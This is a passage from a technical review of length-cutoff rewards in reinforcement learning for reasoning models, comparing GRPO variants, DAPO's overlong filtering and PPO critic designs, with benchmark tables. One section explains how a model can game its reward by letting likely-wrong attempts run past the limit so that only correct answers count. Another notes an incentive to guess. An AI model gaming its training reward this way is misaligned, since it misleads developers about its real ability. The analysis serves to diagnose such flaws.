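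In Liu, Dong and colleagues' model, words and phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" fell from 85 to 28 per correct AIME answer, and the number of steps fell from 245 to 108. These drops are consistent with less checking, but we can't tell from them whether any checks the model dropped were useful.

The reward also favours guessing over reaching the cutoff without an answer. An unfinished output and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. How much guessing helps depends on how far the model has got in its reasoning. When Jayabahu and Adeleke made a model answer competition problems before it had done any reasoning, it was right 16% of the time, compared with 86% at the point where its internal confidence had settled.

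The same model usually kept writing well past that point. On another set of problems, the extra working turned a right answer into a wrong one in 21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in only 5%. Committing to an answer earlier could therefore raise both the finishing rate and the accuracy of a model like this, but on a problem that needs the extra working, it would just produce a wrong answer sooner.

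Guessing is harder to observe than finishing early. More guessing could explain the early fall in accuracy among Skywork's finished outputs, but so could the model starting to finish harder questions. Tracking accuracy on a fixed set of questions that the model already finished would help separate the two explanations. To guess at the last minute, the model would also have to recognise that the limit was close. Hou and colleagues' prompt includes the limit but no running count, so a general habit of committing to an answer early may be easier to learn.

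## How much shorter do outputs get, and what happens to accuracy?

In the three main studies of the truncation reward, answers became 43% to 79% shorter, while average accuracy changed by −3 to +5 percentage points. All three studies started with models that already reasoned at length, trained them further on mathematics problems with a cutoff of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and tested them with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

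| Study | Model | Cutoff in training | Average tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8 → 57.4 |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | the same | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7 → 63.2 |
| | QwQ-32B | the same | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6 → 82.4 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | 4,000 | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7 → 56.7 |
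| | R1-Distill-7B | 4,000 | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0 → 69.7 |
| | Nemotron-8B | 6,000 | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4 → 73.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | 3,500 | 10,178 → 2,186 | 59.0 → 59.9 |
| | R1-Distill-7B | 3,500 | 8,199 → 2,454 | 73.3 → 72.8 |

Each study averages accuracy over its own benchmarks, so the figures are useful for comparing results within a row but are of little use for comparing studies. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The R1-Distill models are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written solutions, without using reinforcement learning.

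### A small model holds its accuracy and a larger one loses some

Hou and colleagues call their method ThinkPrune. They trained on 2,470 problems from past AIME and AMC papers (the AMC is an easier American competition), using plain GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested the models on MATH500, the 2024 AIME, the 2023 AMC and OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems), and averaged the results over 16 or 64 attempts at each question.

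A training run produces many versions of a model. Hou and colleagues published the version with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME was within 10% of the original model's. The 10% is relative, so if the original scored 80%, a version that scored 72% would qualify. A stricter rule might have led to longer answers and better scores.

R1-Distill-1.5B's average accuracy rose slightly. Its scores improved on the AMC (70.3% to 73.2%) and OlympiadBench (44.7% to 46.2%) but fell on the AIME (29.4% to 27.1%). Keeping the limit fixed at 4,000 tokens instead of tightening it gave a higher average accuracy (58.2%) but longer answers (5,232 tokens). QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, and its AIME score fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. Its AIME answers could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to about 8,000 with little loss of accuracy,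 but accuracy dropped sharply when they got shorter than that.

Hou and colleagues think the difference comes from how much reinforcement learning each model had already had. QwQ-32B and DeepScaleR-1.5B had already been trained with it, but R1-Distill-1.5B had not. Rewarding correct answers could therefore still improve R1-Distill-1.5B's accuracy, and that improvement can hide a loss caused by the cutoff.

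R1-Distill-1.5B had so much room to improve that matching its starting accuracy is a low bar. After training with the 4,000-token limit, it scores 58.2% with answers of 5,232 tokens. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after another team's reinforcement learning, scores 65.7% with answers of similar length (5,914 tokens). This comparison is rough because DeepScaleR was trained separately on different data. That may explain much of the 7.5-point gap, so the gap isn't an estimate of how much the cutoff reduces accuracy.

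The trained models often exceeded their training limit when the test allowed longer outputs. After the final training stage, which had a 2,000-token limit, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 5,631 tokens on the AIME and QwQ-32B averaged 7,631. Hou and colleagues think this shows the models can still reason at length on hard problems. A developer who needs a firm cap on length therefore has to enforce one when the model is in use.

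Training saves more tokens than a cap alone for similar accuracy. For comparison, the researchers cut off the original model's chain of thought at a set number of tokens and made it answer at once. On MATH500, the trained version of R1-Distill-1.5B reached accuracy similar to the capped original's with about half as many thinking tokens.

### Why plain GRPO lost accuracy at 4,000 tokens

Liu, Dong and colleagues, an NVIDIA-led team, saw a clearer loss of accuracy when they trained R1-Distill-7B with plain GRPO and a 4,000-token limit. Its AIME answers got steadily shorter and its accuracy kept falling. They blame the training algorithm rather than the cutoff, so their method, DLER ("Doing Length Penalty Right"), keeps the cutoff and changes the algorithm.

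Part of the trouble is noise in the advantages. With a tight limit, many groups contain only one or two successes, and GRPO reinforces these strongly. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, while eight successes among 16 get +1 each. But the lone success may have been the attempt that happened to finish in time. Before training, the researchers' measure of how much the advantages vary was 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit and 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit.

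Their repair is batch-wise normalisation. The software still subtracts the group's mean from each reward, but then divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of 512 questions:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Aᵢ(normalised) = (Aᵢ − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A)

In the example, the lone success has a centred reward of 0.94 and each of the eight successes has 0.5. Both are now divided by the same number, so the lone success counts 1.9 times as much as one of the eight, instead of 3.9 times. With this change, accuracy started to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% above plain GRPO at a similar length.

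The measured recovery is better evidence than the accompanying proof. Liu, Dong and colleagues try to prove that noisier rewards make GRPO's advantages more biased, but they treat rewards as normally distributed even though every reward is 0 or 1. Their last step also assumes that a factor grows with the noise, when under their own formula it generally shrinks.

Batch-wise normalisation did not restore all the lost accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the remaining loss to entropy collapse, in which a model comes to put nearly all its probability on a few continuations and stops trying others. They suspect the collapse comes from GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. This limit mainly holds back increases for rare tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.012, while a token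 that starts at 0.9 can never reach its ceiling of 1.08 because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

Only about 1% of tokens hit the limits, but many of them were words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. DLER raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. With this change, entropy dropped at first and then rose again. The change partly works against the length cutoff, because the words it protects also tend to make answers longer.

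The remaining problem is silent groups, where every attempt at a question gets the same result. Early in training these were mostly questions where every attempt failed, but later every attempt succeeded on nearly 40% of questions. DLER replaces both kinds with new questions, using *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling filter. With all the repairs in place, output length fell quickly, but instead of staying at around 2,000 tokens, it climbed back towards the limit as the model began to solve harder questions some of the time.

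### What the repaired recipe achieves

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B for 450 steps on a public set of 40,000 competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, its average answer shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while its accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%. Accuracy also rose on the other four benchmarks, most on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, from 49.8% to 53.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, including from 29.8% to 34.4% on AIME. Both models' average AIME answers were shorter than the training limit, unlike those of the ThinkPrune models.

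These results show that training with a tight cutoff need not make a small model less accurate than it was. But the R1-Distill models could still gain from reinforcement learning of any kind, and those gains may have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by the cutoff. To measure the cutoff's effect, one would have to compare the trained model with one that had the same repairs, data and number of steps but a generous limit.

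Training also reduces the number of different questions the model can solve over repeated attempts, which average accuracy doesn't show. When the 7-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each AIME question, the original solves 83.3% of the questions at least once and the DLER version 75.2%. Their success rates on a single attempt are almost equal, so the trained model's successes must be concentrated on fewer questions, and each extra attempt it makes is less likely to solve a new one. It needs 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. The researchers stress that those 256 short attempts, run in parallel, take 85 seconds per question, while the original needs 221 seconds for its 16. This helps someone who can check the answers and mainly cares about waiting time.

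Another version of the recipe adjusts the cutoff for each question. If more than half of the model's attempts at a question are correct, the cutoff drops to 2,000 tokens; otherwise it stays at 4,000. Another 150 steps of this training shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by a further 10%, to 2,167 tokens. Its AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, while its OlympiadBench accuracy rose slightly. The smaller model's answers shrank by 15%, to 2,106 tokens, with no change in AIME accuracy.

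The recipe did less well on Nemotron-8B, a stronger NVIDIA model. Under a 6,000-token limit, its answers became 54% shorter, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5% and its MATH score from 95.4% to 95.0%. Small gains on the other three benchmarks kept the average in the table unchanged. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training problems, which they think are too easy for a model already trained on better private data.

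The remedy needs no further training. It subtracts the original model's parameters from the trained model's, keeps only the largest 25% of the changes, multiplies those by 0.7 and adds them back to the original. The merged model scores 66.7% on the AIME and 95.2% on MATH, with answers averaging 3,237 tokens, up from 2,735. Simply averaging the two models either recovered little accuracy or lost much of the reduction in length.

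### From truncation reward to imitation

Zhao and colleagues go further and remove most of GRPO. They start from the direction in which GRPO moves the model's parameters. If the software makes only one update for each batch of rollouts, the limits on probability changes have no effect, and the direction is the average over the group's G rollouts of

(1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ [Aᵢ + β(π_ref/π − 1)] × ∇log π(oᵢ,ₜ)

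Here π is the probability the model gives token t, and π_ref is the probability the reference copy gives it. ∇log π is the change in the parameters that would make the token more probable, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

Zhao and colleagues first remove the drift penalty. It normally keeps a model close to the outputs on which a learned reward model is reliable, but a program that checks answers and counts tokens stays reliable when the outputs change. Without the penalty, Aᵢ is left in the brackets. Next, they remove the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in groups where the rewards are nearly equal. They also stop subtracting the group's mean, because they think this helps a model that still has to discover how to reason, whereas theirs only has to favour the shorter of the solutions it already produces. After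 these two changes, Aᵢ equals the reward Rᵢ.

Under a truncation reward Rᵢ is 0 or 1, so every failed rollout drops out of the sum and every success has a weight of 1:

(1/G) × Σ over successes of (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ ∇log π(oᵢ,ₜ)

This has the same form as the update in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given text token by token. Here, the texts are the model's own answers, sampled just before each update and kept only if they are correct and within the limit. For the four attempts at 17 × 24, training would amount to imitating the one that boxed 408 after 150 tokens.

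The method is still reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it matches REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. When every token has equal weight, subtracting a constant from the rewards makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Failed answers still become rarer, because probabilities add up to 1 and successful answers take a larger share.

Equal weights turned out to be essential. With each success divided by its own length, as in the formula above, training collapsed: after about 250 steps both output length and accuracy were close to zero. In GRPO, the lighter penalty on long failures offsets the bias towards short successes, but here failures play no part. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide by M, the length of the longest successful rollout in the batch. For B questions, the quantity they maximise is

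J = (1/(B × G)) × Σ over successes of (1/M) × Σₜ log π(oₜ)

The short answers that the model learns to imitate also have to come from its current version. In one comparison, the researchers collected enough successful answers for 50 training steps, trained on that fixed set, and repeated the procedure seven times. Answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially.

### Results of the simpler method, and a rerun of ThinkPrune

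With a 3,500-token limit and eight rollouts per question, this method shortened the answers of R1-Distill-1.5B by 79% and those of R1-Distill-7B by 70%. The benchmarks were MATH500, the 2023 AMC, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each training step took about half the memory and time of a GRPO step with the same kind of reward.

Average accuracy hardly changed, but scores on individual benchmarks moved in both directions. The smaller model's score rose from 25.3% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 and fell from 26.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2025. The larger model lost 1.6 points on MATH500 and gained 1.4 on AIME 2025, where its answers averaged 4,039 tokens, somewhat over the training limit.

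Zhao and colleagues also ran ThinkPrune, and it did worse than Hou and colleagues' results suggested. The average accuracy of R1-Distill-7B, which Hou and colleagues had not tried, fell from 73.3% to 69.7%, and its answers became about half as long. Its accuracy dropped 8.1 points on AIME 2024 and 7.3 on AIME 2025. R1-Distill-1.5B's average accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.8%, whereas Hou and colleagues had found a small gain.

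Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, and ThinkPrune's results depend on which version of the model one keeps. Still, the rerun agrees with what Liu, Dong and colleagues saw under plain GRPO. Of the five ThinkPrune results in the two papers, four show accuracy falling by 2 to 4 points and one shows a gain of less than 1 point. It seems reasonable to expect a similar loss from a tight cutoff with plain GRPO. The two later methods appear to avoid most of that loss on the same small models.

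### How much the small differences mean

The AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over many attempts removes most of the luck in sampling, but the score still depends on only 30 questions. If training changes the success rate on a typical question by 15 points up or down, the average change over 30 questions has a standard error of 15/√30, or about 2.7 points. Nemotron's 2.9-point loss on the AIME and its recovery after merging could therefore both be noise, and R1-Distill-7B's move from 55.4% to 55.6% is compatible with a true gain or loss of several points.

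MATH500 is larger, with each question worth only 0.2 points, but R1-Distill-7B already scored about 93% on it, so it is a weak measure of hard reasoning. The averages also give the 30-question AIME the same weight as the 500 MATH questions. Agreement between benchmarks is more informative. QwQ-32B lost accuracy on all four of its tests, and R1-Distill-7B gained on all five under DLER.

Zhao and colleagues' AIME scores may be noisier than they look. They describe making 64 attempts per question, and report that the original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 50.0% of the 2024 questions at least once. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the same model on the same exam with the same sampling settings, and found that it solved 80.0% at least once in 64 attempts and 53.3% in four. The mismatch suggests that Zhao and colleagues calculated some of their scores from far fewer than 64 attempts.

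Outputs also don't always get much shorter. In an earlier example, a model's output shrank by only 7.6% under a 4,096-token limit. Jayabahu and Adeleke gave each problem its own budget, and in their best run, outputs on AMC problems were only 4.5% shorter, though accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0%.

### Larger models and other subjects

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far. The researchers, from Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, applied a truncation reward to seven models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with limits between 6,000 and 16,000 tokens and 24 rollouts per question. They tested the models on the 2025 AIME with eight attempts at each question.

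| Qwen3 model | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14,900 → 8,900 | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 → 36.7 |
| 1.7B | 17,700 → 11,200 | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| 4B Instruct | 9,100 → 4,800 | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| 4B Thinking | 20,900 → 16,000 | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 |
| 8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
| 30B Instruct | 6,900 → 5,100 | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 → 76.7 |
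| 30B Thinking | 17,300 → 14,800 | 84.2 → 86.3 | 96.7 → 96.7 |

No model lost accuracy on a single attempt. Outputs became 14% to 47% shorter, a smaller reduction than in the three earlier studies. The strongest model's outputs shrank least, partly because its 16,000-token limit was close to the length it already wrote. The share of questions solved at least once fell for three of the four largest models. Each drop was only one or two questions, but in the same direction as the DLER result with 16 attempts.

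The difficulty of the training questions mattered a good deal. In trials with R1-Distill-1.5B, Wu and colleagues classed a problem as easier if more than half of eight attempts at it succeeded, and as harder otherwise. Training only on the harder problems made outputs collapse in length and lowered accuracy on the AMC and OlympiadBench. Training only on the easier ones was stable, and the model did as well on the 2025 AIME as one trained on all the problems. The researchers used only easier questions for the Qwen3 models, so the good results in the table are due to that choice as much as to the cutoff.

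They also tested the two 30-billion-parameter models on a private benchmark covering ten subject areas, although all the training had been on mathematics. The Instruct model's answers became 34% shorter, and its accuracy went from 25.2% to 24.9%. The Thinking model's answers became 13% shorter, and its accuracy went from 30.7% to 30.0%. The reduction in length clearly carries over to other subjects. A small loss of accuracy may carry over too, since the Thinking model scored lower in eight of the ten areas, though mostly by less than a percentage point.

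An average can also combine a gain on easy cases with a larger loss on hard ones. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to make decisions. With a 2,048-token budget, its accuracy rose by 2.5 points on cases where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points on cases where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. The developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens to limit that loss. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same training data. The 4,000-token budget substantially harmed complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token budget gave better results with only moderately longer answers. The reward in those runs also included a separate term for saving tokens, so the results don't show the effect of the cutoff alone.

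There is little evidence for much larger models. In Tang and colleagues' runs with a trillion-parameter model, reward was only slightly lower with a 16,000-token limit than with a 32,000-token limit. This is encouraging, but both limits are far higher than the 4,000-token limit in the earlier studies.

No study has yet isolated the effect of a length cutoff on coding agents, which work through many steps using software tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that gets no reward for correctness if it exhausts its token budget. After reinforcement learning, the agent matched its earlier performance on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, with fewer tokens. But its reward also included a penalty that grew with length, so either the cutoff or the penalty could have produced the saving. *FrogNano* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, also uses a graded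 length penalty, and it gives half the reward instead of none when the agent solves the task but hits a limit on tokens, turns or time.

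## Should a cut-off answer count as a failure?

A truncation reward gives 0 to a sound attempt that reaches the length limit, just as it does to one stuck in a loop. Yang and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot reliably reward an output that stops before the final answer, even if its reasoning was useful.

Developers handle truncated rollouts in four ways. Some score them 0, like wrong answers. Some score them lower than wrong answers, for instance −1. Some add a penalty that grows as an output nears the limit, so that outputs that finish just before it also get a lower reward. Others use overlong filtering, which leaves truncated rollouts out of the model's update.

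The earlier group of eight attempts shows how much the choice matters. Two were correct, two were short and wrong, and the 4,000-token limit cut off the other four, of which two were slowly heading for the right answer and two were looping. Filtering has two columns because the software can compute the advantages from all eight attempts or only from the four that finished.

| Rollouts | Score 0 | Score −1 | Filter, advantages from all eight | Filter, advantages from the four that finished |
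|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two) | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Short and wrong (two) | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Slow but on course (two) | −0.58 | −0.90 | no update | no update |
| Looping (two) | −0.58 | −0.90 | no update | no update |

Filtering out cut-off answers avoids penalizing slow attempts, but it also leaves loops unpenalized. Scoring cut-off answers −1 gives the short wrong answers a positive advantage, because they score above the group's average.

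### The case for filtering

*DAPO* argues against penalising truncated rollouts because this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. It treats such penalties as noise in the reward, which can make the reward a misleading signal of whether the reasoning was valid. In its experiments, training became much more stable when the update excluded truncated rollouts.

Their evidence comes from training a 32-billion-parameter base model and adding their changes one after another. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, and adding overlong filtering raised this to 36%. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the AIME has so few questions. The plain GRPO run was also unstable for other reasons, including entropy collapse, so filtering might help less in an already stable run.

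### A penalty that starts before the limit

*DAPO* also proposes a ramp, which it calls soft overlong punishment. Let L be the maximum number of tokens and B the length of a buffer just below it. The software adds this term to the reward for correctness:

R_length = 0 if |o| ≤ L − B

R_length = (L − B − |o|) / B if L − B < |o| ≤ L

R_length = −1 if |o| > L

The team set L to 20,480 and B to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. With DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens scores 1, one of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one that ends at the limit scores 0. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens scores −1, and a rollout that hits the limit without an answer scores −2.

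A late correct answer therefore scores higher than an early wrong one, and a truncated rollout scores lower than either. With or without the ramp, a correct answer just inside the limit scores two points more than a truncated rollout, so the ramp doesn't soften the drop at the limit. It does add an incentive to finish earlier, but only for outputs that reach the buffer.

In the same series of runs, the AIME score rose from 38% to 41% at the step that introduced the ramp. It is unclear whether that step kept the filter or replaced it with the ramp. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze's blog post against filtering, quotes the documentation of verl, the software library that DAPO's code builds on. According to verl's documentation, most of DAPO's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with the ramp.

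### The benefit shrinks as the limit rises

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with length limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage they compared two runs from the same starting model, one that filtered out truncated rollouts and one that gave them a negative reward.

With an 8,000-token limit, about 30% of outputs were cut off at the start of training, and filtering them out clearly helped. Filtering helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the run without filtering did better. The researchers think penalties at a tight limit add a lot of noise because they fall on so many outputs. At the loosest limit, the penalties made the model more concise, so its answers fitted more easily into the 32,000 tokens that the tests allowed.

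If the unfiltered model led only because its answers fit the token limit better, doubling the limit should close the gap. On mathematics, it nearly did. The unfiltered model led by 1.2 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME with 32,000 tokens, and by 0.6 and 0.3 points with 64,000. These leads are small enough to be noise, since the researchers put the standard deviation of a 2024 AIME score at 0.7 points. But on the newer of two sets of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the lead stayed at about 3 points (48.7% against 45.7%). This counts against a claim by the developers of DeepCoder, a coding model, that filtering helps a model use a longer limit after training.

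The stages differed in more than their token limits. The questions were fairly simple at 8,000 tokens and mostly hard from 24,000 onwards, and by the last stage the model had already trained with filtering three times. Results at a tight limit also vary between teams. The Skywork team saw no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens, although many of its rollouts exceeded the limit at first.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with two 8-billion-parameter models. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. At 20,000 tokens, the filter mostly removed outputs that repeated themselves or never ended, whereas at 8,000 a larger share was ordinary reasoning that needed more tokens. Filtering can only protect good reasoning if the truncated rollouts contain some, so the content of those rollouts explains the pattern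 better than the limit itself does.

The filter also affected length. With a 20,000-token cutoff, the filtered model wrote longer outputs than the unfiltered one, which makes sense if nothing penalises overruns. With an 8,000-token cutoff it wrote shorter ones, which is harder to explain because removing a penalty on long outputs shouldn't shorten them.

### When filtering makes overruns more common

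Filtering out truncated rollouts may not help even when the length limit is low. Researchers training a 14-billion-parameter model that runs code while it reasons tried it with limits of 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, and found that it brought no benefit and raised the share of rollouts that overran. They suspect that many of these rollouts were repetitive, and that without a penalty, training did nothing to discourage them. When they counted truncated rollouts as failures instead, the truncation ratio rose above 10% several times during the 8,000-token stage but soon fell again.

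The models' different starting output lengths may explain why this team and Liu, Yang and colleagues got different results. The code-running model averaged about 1,000 tokens when reinforcement learning began, so an output that reached the 8,000-token limit had probably gone wrong. The other model averaged more than 5,000, so ordinary reasoning could reach the same limit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect on repetition. They trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Without filtering, repetitive, unending outputs made up a growing share of its truncated rollouts. That share fell and stayed low when they used filtering. They conclude that the model got better at recognising when an answer is complete.

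The two results are compatible because one concerns the truncation ratio, which is the share of all rollouts that overrun, and the other concerns the share of overrunning rollouts that are repetitive. Suppose that 10 of 100 rollouts overrun and 8 of those loop. If filtering raises the number of overruns to 20, of which 8 loop, the truncation ratio doubles while the looping share falls from 80% to 40%. A developer who tracks only the looping share could miss the increase in overruns.

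### Why truncation can climb towards 100%

The clearest failure of filtering comes from PPO and involves the critic, a second network that predicts rewards. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules while training a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with partial credit and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Without filtering of truncated rollouts, the reward collapsed repeatedly. With truncated rollouts removed from the training of both the model and the critic, the average reward of finished outputs rose, but the truncation ratio approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. The best of the three rules removed truncated rollouts only from the model's update and kept them in the critic's training data.

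A short derivation shows why the critic matters so much. As before, let f be the finishing rate, and let a be the average reward of finished outputs, which is their accuracy when the reward is pass/fail. Write ∇ for the direction in which the model's parameters must move to raise a quantity. PPO weights each rollout by its reward R minus the critic's prediction b. If π is the probability of a rollout, the average update from finished rollouts alone is

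Σ π (R − b) ∇log π = Σ (R − b) ∇π = ∇(f × a) − b∇f

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The second holds because, over the finished rollouts, the products πR add up to f × a and the probabilities π add up to f. Expanding ∇(f × a) gives

f∇a + (a − b)∇f

The first term makes finished outputs better and the second makes the model finish more often. If the critic also trains only on finished outputs, it learns to predict their average reward, so b = a and the second term vanishes. Training then improves the reward of finished outputs but does not reward finishing.

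This can make things worse, because the model can avoid being marked wrong by running past the limit. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 rollouts finished and 42 of them were right, or 70%. If the model lets 12 of the 18 wrong attempts run past the limit, 42 of the remaining 48 are right, or 87.5%. Training teaches the model to raise this percentage, even though it solves no more questions than before.

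If the critic sees every rollout and truncated ones score 0, it predicts b = f × a. The second term then becomes a(1 − f)∇f, which favours finishing. Zhou and colleagues call this setup actor-only filtering, where the actor is the model itself.

Without filtering, the corresponding term would be a∇f. Actor-only filtering therefore keeps a fraction 1 − f of the usual pressure to finish, which is the share of rollouts that overrun. If 5% of rollouts overrun, only 5% of the pressure remains. The pressure grows as overruns become more common, which should prevent a runaway rise, but it does little to remove the last few.

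The derivation assumes that the critic's predictions are exact and treats each rollout as a single choice. Zhou and colleagues note that the result may not hold exactly when the critic makes a prediction at every token, as it does in practice. But they saw the same pattern on mathematics with an 8,192-token limit, where filtering both networks raised the truncation ratio and lowered test scores.

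Actor-only filtering did not keep training stable by itself. On the programming problems, two of three runs collapsed. On mathematics, it performed about as well as unfiltered training for a while and then collapsed, with a best 2024 AIME score of 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary PPO. The full EasyPPO method, which adds two changes to stabilize the critic, reached 65.5%, and none of its runs collapsed. All the EasyPPO runs used actor-only filtering, so they don't show whether the critic changes would have worked as well without filtering.

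### Does filtering remove all the pressure?

The post by kalomaze argues more broadly against filtering out overlong answers, whatever the algorithm, and calls masking them "the absence of pressure." Nobody filters out these answers once people are using a model, so a model trained only on outputs that finish learns from a different mix than the one it will produce. Filtering also removes a disproportionate share of outputs on harder problems, because these tend to need longer reasoning.

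The post's main example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project. Its team called overlong filtering essential to stability, but then found that rewards went up while scores on separate tests went down. They attributed the problem to small batches and reported roughly stable results after moving from 32 questions per batch to 128. But kalomaze thinks one of the 128-question runs also seems to be heading for collapse. The post acknowledges too many other possible causes to prove that filtering was to blame, so this is only a suspicion.

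A more technical complaint, from kalomaze, is that DAPO's method computes the advantages from the whole group before removing the truncated rollouts. Those rollouts lower the average used to judge the others but get no update themselves. In kalomaze's view, this adds a second bias to the first.

The formula from the PPO case suggests that this second bias is useful. In GRPO, the group's average reward serves as b. If the average includes the truncated rollouts, some pressure to finish remains, as in actor-only filtering. If the software removed those rollouts before averaging, b would be the average reward of the finished rollouts and the pressure would disappear, as it did when Zhou and colleagues filtered both networks.

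In the earlier group, six rollouts finish correctly and two overrun. Computing advantages over the whole group gives each of the six +0.58, which makes finished answers more likely. If only the finished rollouts are used, all six have the same reward and the group contributes nothing. The post's slogan is therefore accurate for the second procedure but too strong for the first, which it criticises.

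This may also be why answers can get shorter even with filtering. In the 8,000-token stage, the average answer from Liu, Yang and colleagues' model fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, apparently with the filter on. If the software computed the advantages before filtering, about 30% of the usual pressure to finish would have remained, since 30% of rollouts overran.

### Scoring a truncated rollout below a wrong answer

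*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) penalizes overlong answers instead of filtering them out. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1. Overlong answers score lower than wrong ones because, in early experiments, about 10% of outputs repeated themselves excessively and became abnormally long.

A third score also lets the model learn from groups without a correct answer. If four rollouts are wrong and four overrun, every advantage is zero under a truncation reward. With a third score, the wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the overlong ones −1. This teaches the model to finish, but it also makes those wrong answers more likely.

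Tan and colleagues found that this problem could mislead training and lower accuracy. They fixed it by capping the advantage of a wrong answer at 0. In the group of eight, the advantage of the short wrong answers then falls from +0.30 to 0, and in the group without a correct answer only the overlong rollouts affect the update. The cap stops training from reinforcing wrong answers, but in these groups it doesn't discourage them either. A guess that is almost certainly wrong still scores better than an answer that is cut off, so the incentive to guess is stronger than under a plain truncation reward.

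In their tests on R1-Distill-7B with a limit of 16,000 tokens, about 110 of every 1,024 outputs were overlong with plain GRPO, compared with one or two with their method. The average test answer shrank from 7,591 tokens to 4,656. Average accuracy was almost the same as with plain GRPO (71.1% against 71.3%), although it was 2 to 3 points lower on each AIME. But the method also includes a graded length penalty and reinforces text less if it comes after the model has found the answer. Either of these could have reduced the overruns, so the results don't show what effect the score of −1 had by itself.

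### Matching the rule to the training run

The results may conflict because the right rule depends on what the truncated rollouts contain. A developer can check this by letting the model continue a sample of them with a much higher limit. If many reach a correct answer, the cutoff is penalising sound reasoning, but if most still don't finish, exempting them from the penalty would protect little useful reasoning.

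Scoring truncated rollouts 0 is best supported when the aim is to shorten outputs, because filtering them out removes much of the pressure to finish that makes a cutoff shorten outputs. The studies that cut answers by half or more gave truncated rollouts no reward. Scoring them 0 also has support when most overruns are loops, as was suspected with the code-running model, and when the limit is loose, as in the 32,000-token stage.

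Filtering is best supported when the limit exists to save computing power and many of the answers that exceed it are sound. The gains at 8,000 tokens fit this description, and in the four-stage run the model later got more room to reason. Truncated rollouts should still count in the group's average or the critic's training, and the truncation ratio needs monitoring. Enough rollouts also have to finish. Verma (2026) describes a case in *What Broke & Why* where filtering discarded most of the batch and left too few rollouts in each group to compare, so learning stalled and the remedy was to raise the limit.

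The other two rules have less evidence behind them. A ramp makes sense for a model that already finishes most of its answers but sometimes runs close to the limit, since it affects only outputs in the buffer. The main evidence for it is the three-point gain in DAPO's series of runs. A score of −1 is reasonable if loops are common and the software caps the advantage of wrong answers, but no experiment has compared it with a score of 0 with everything else the same.

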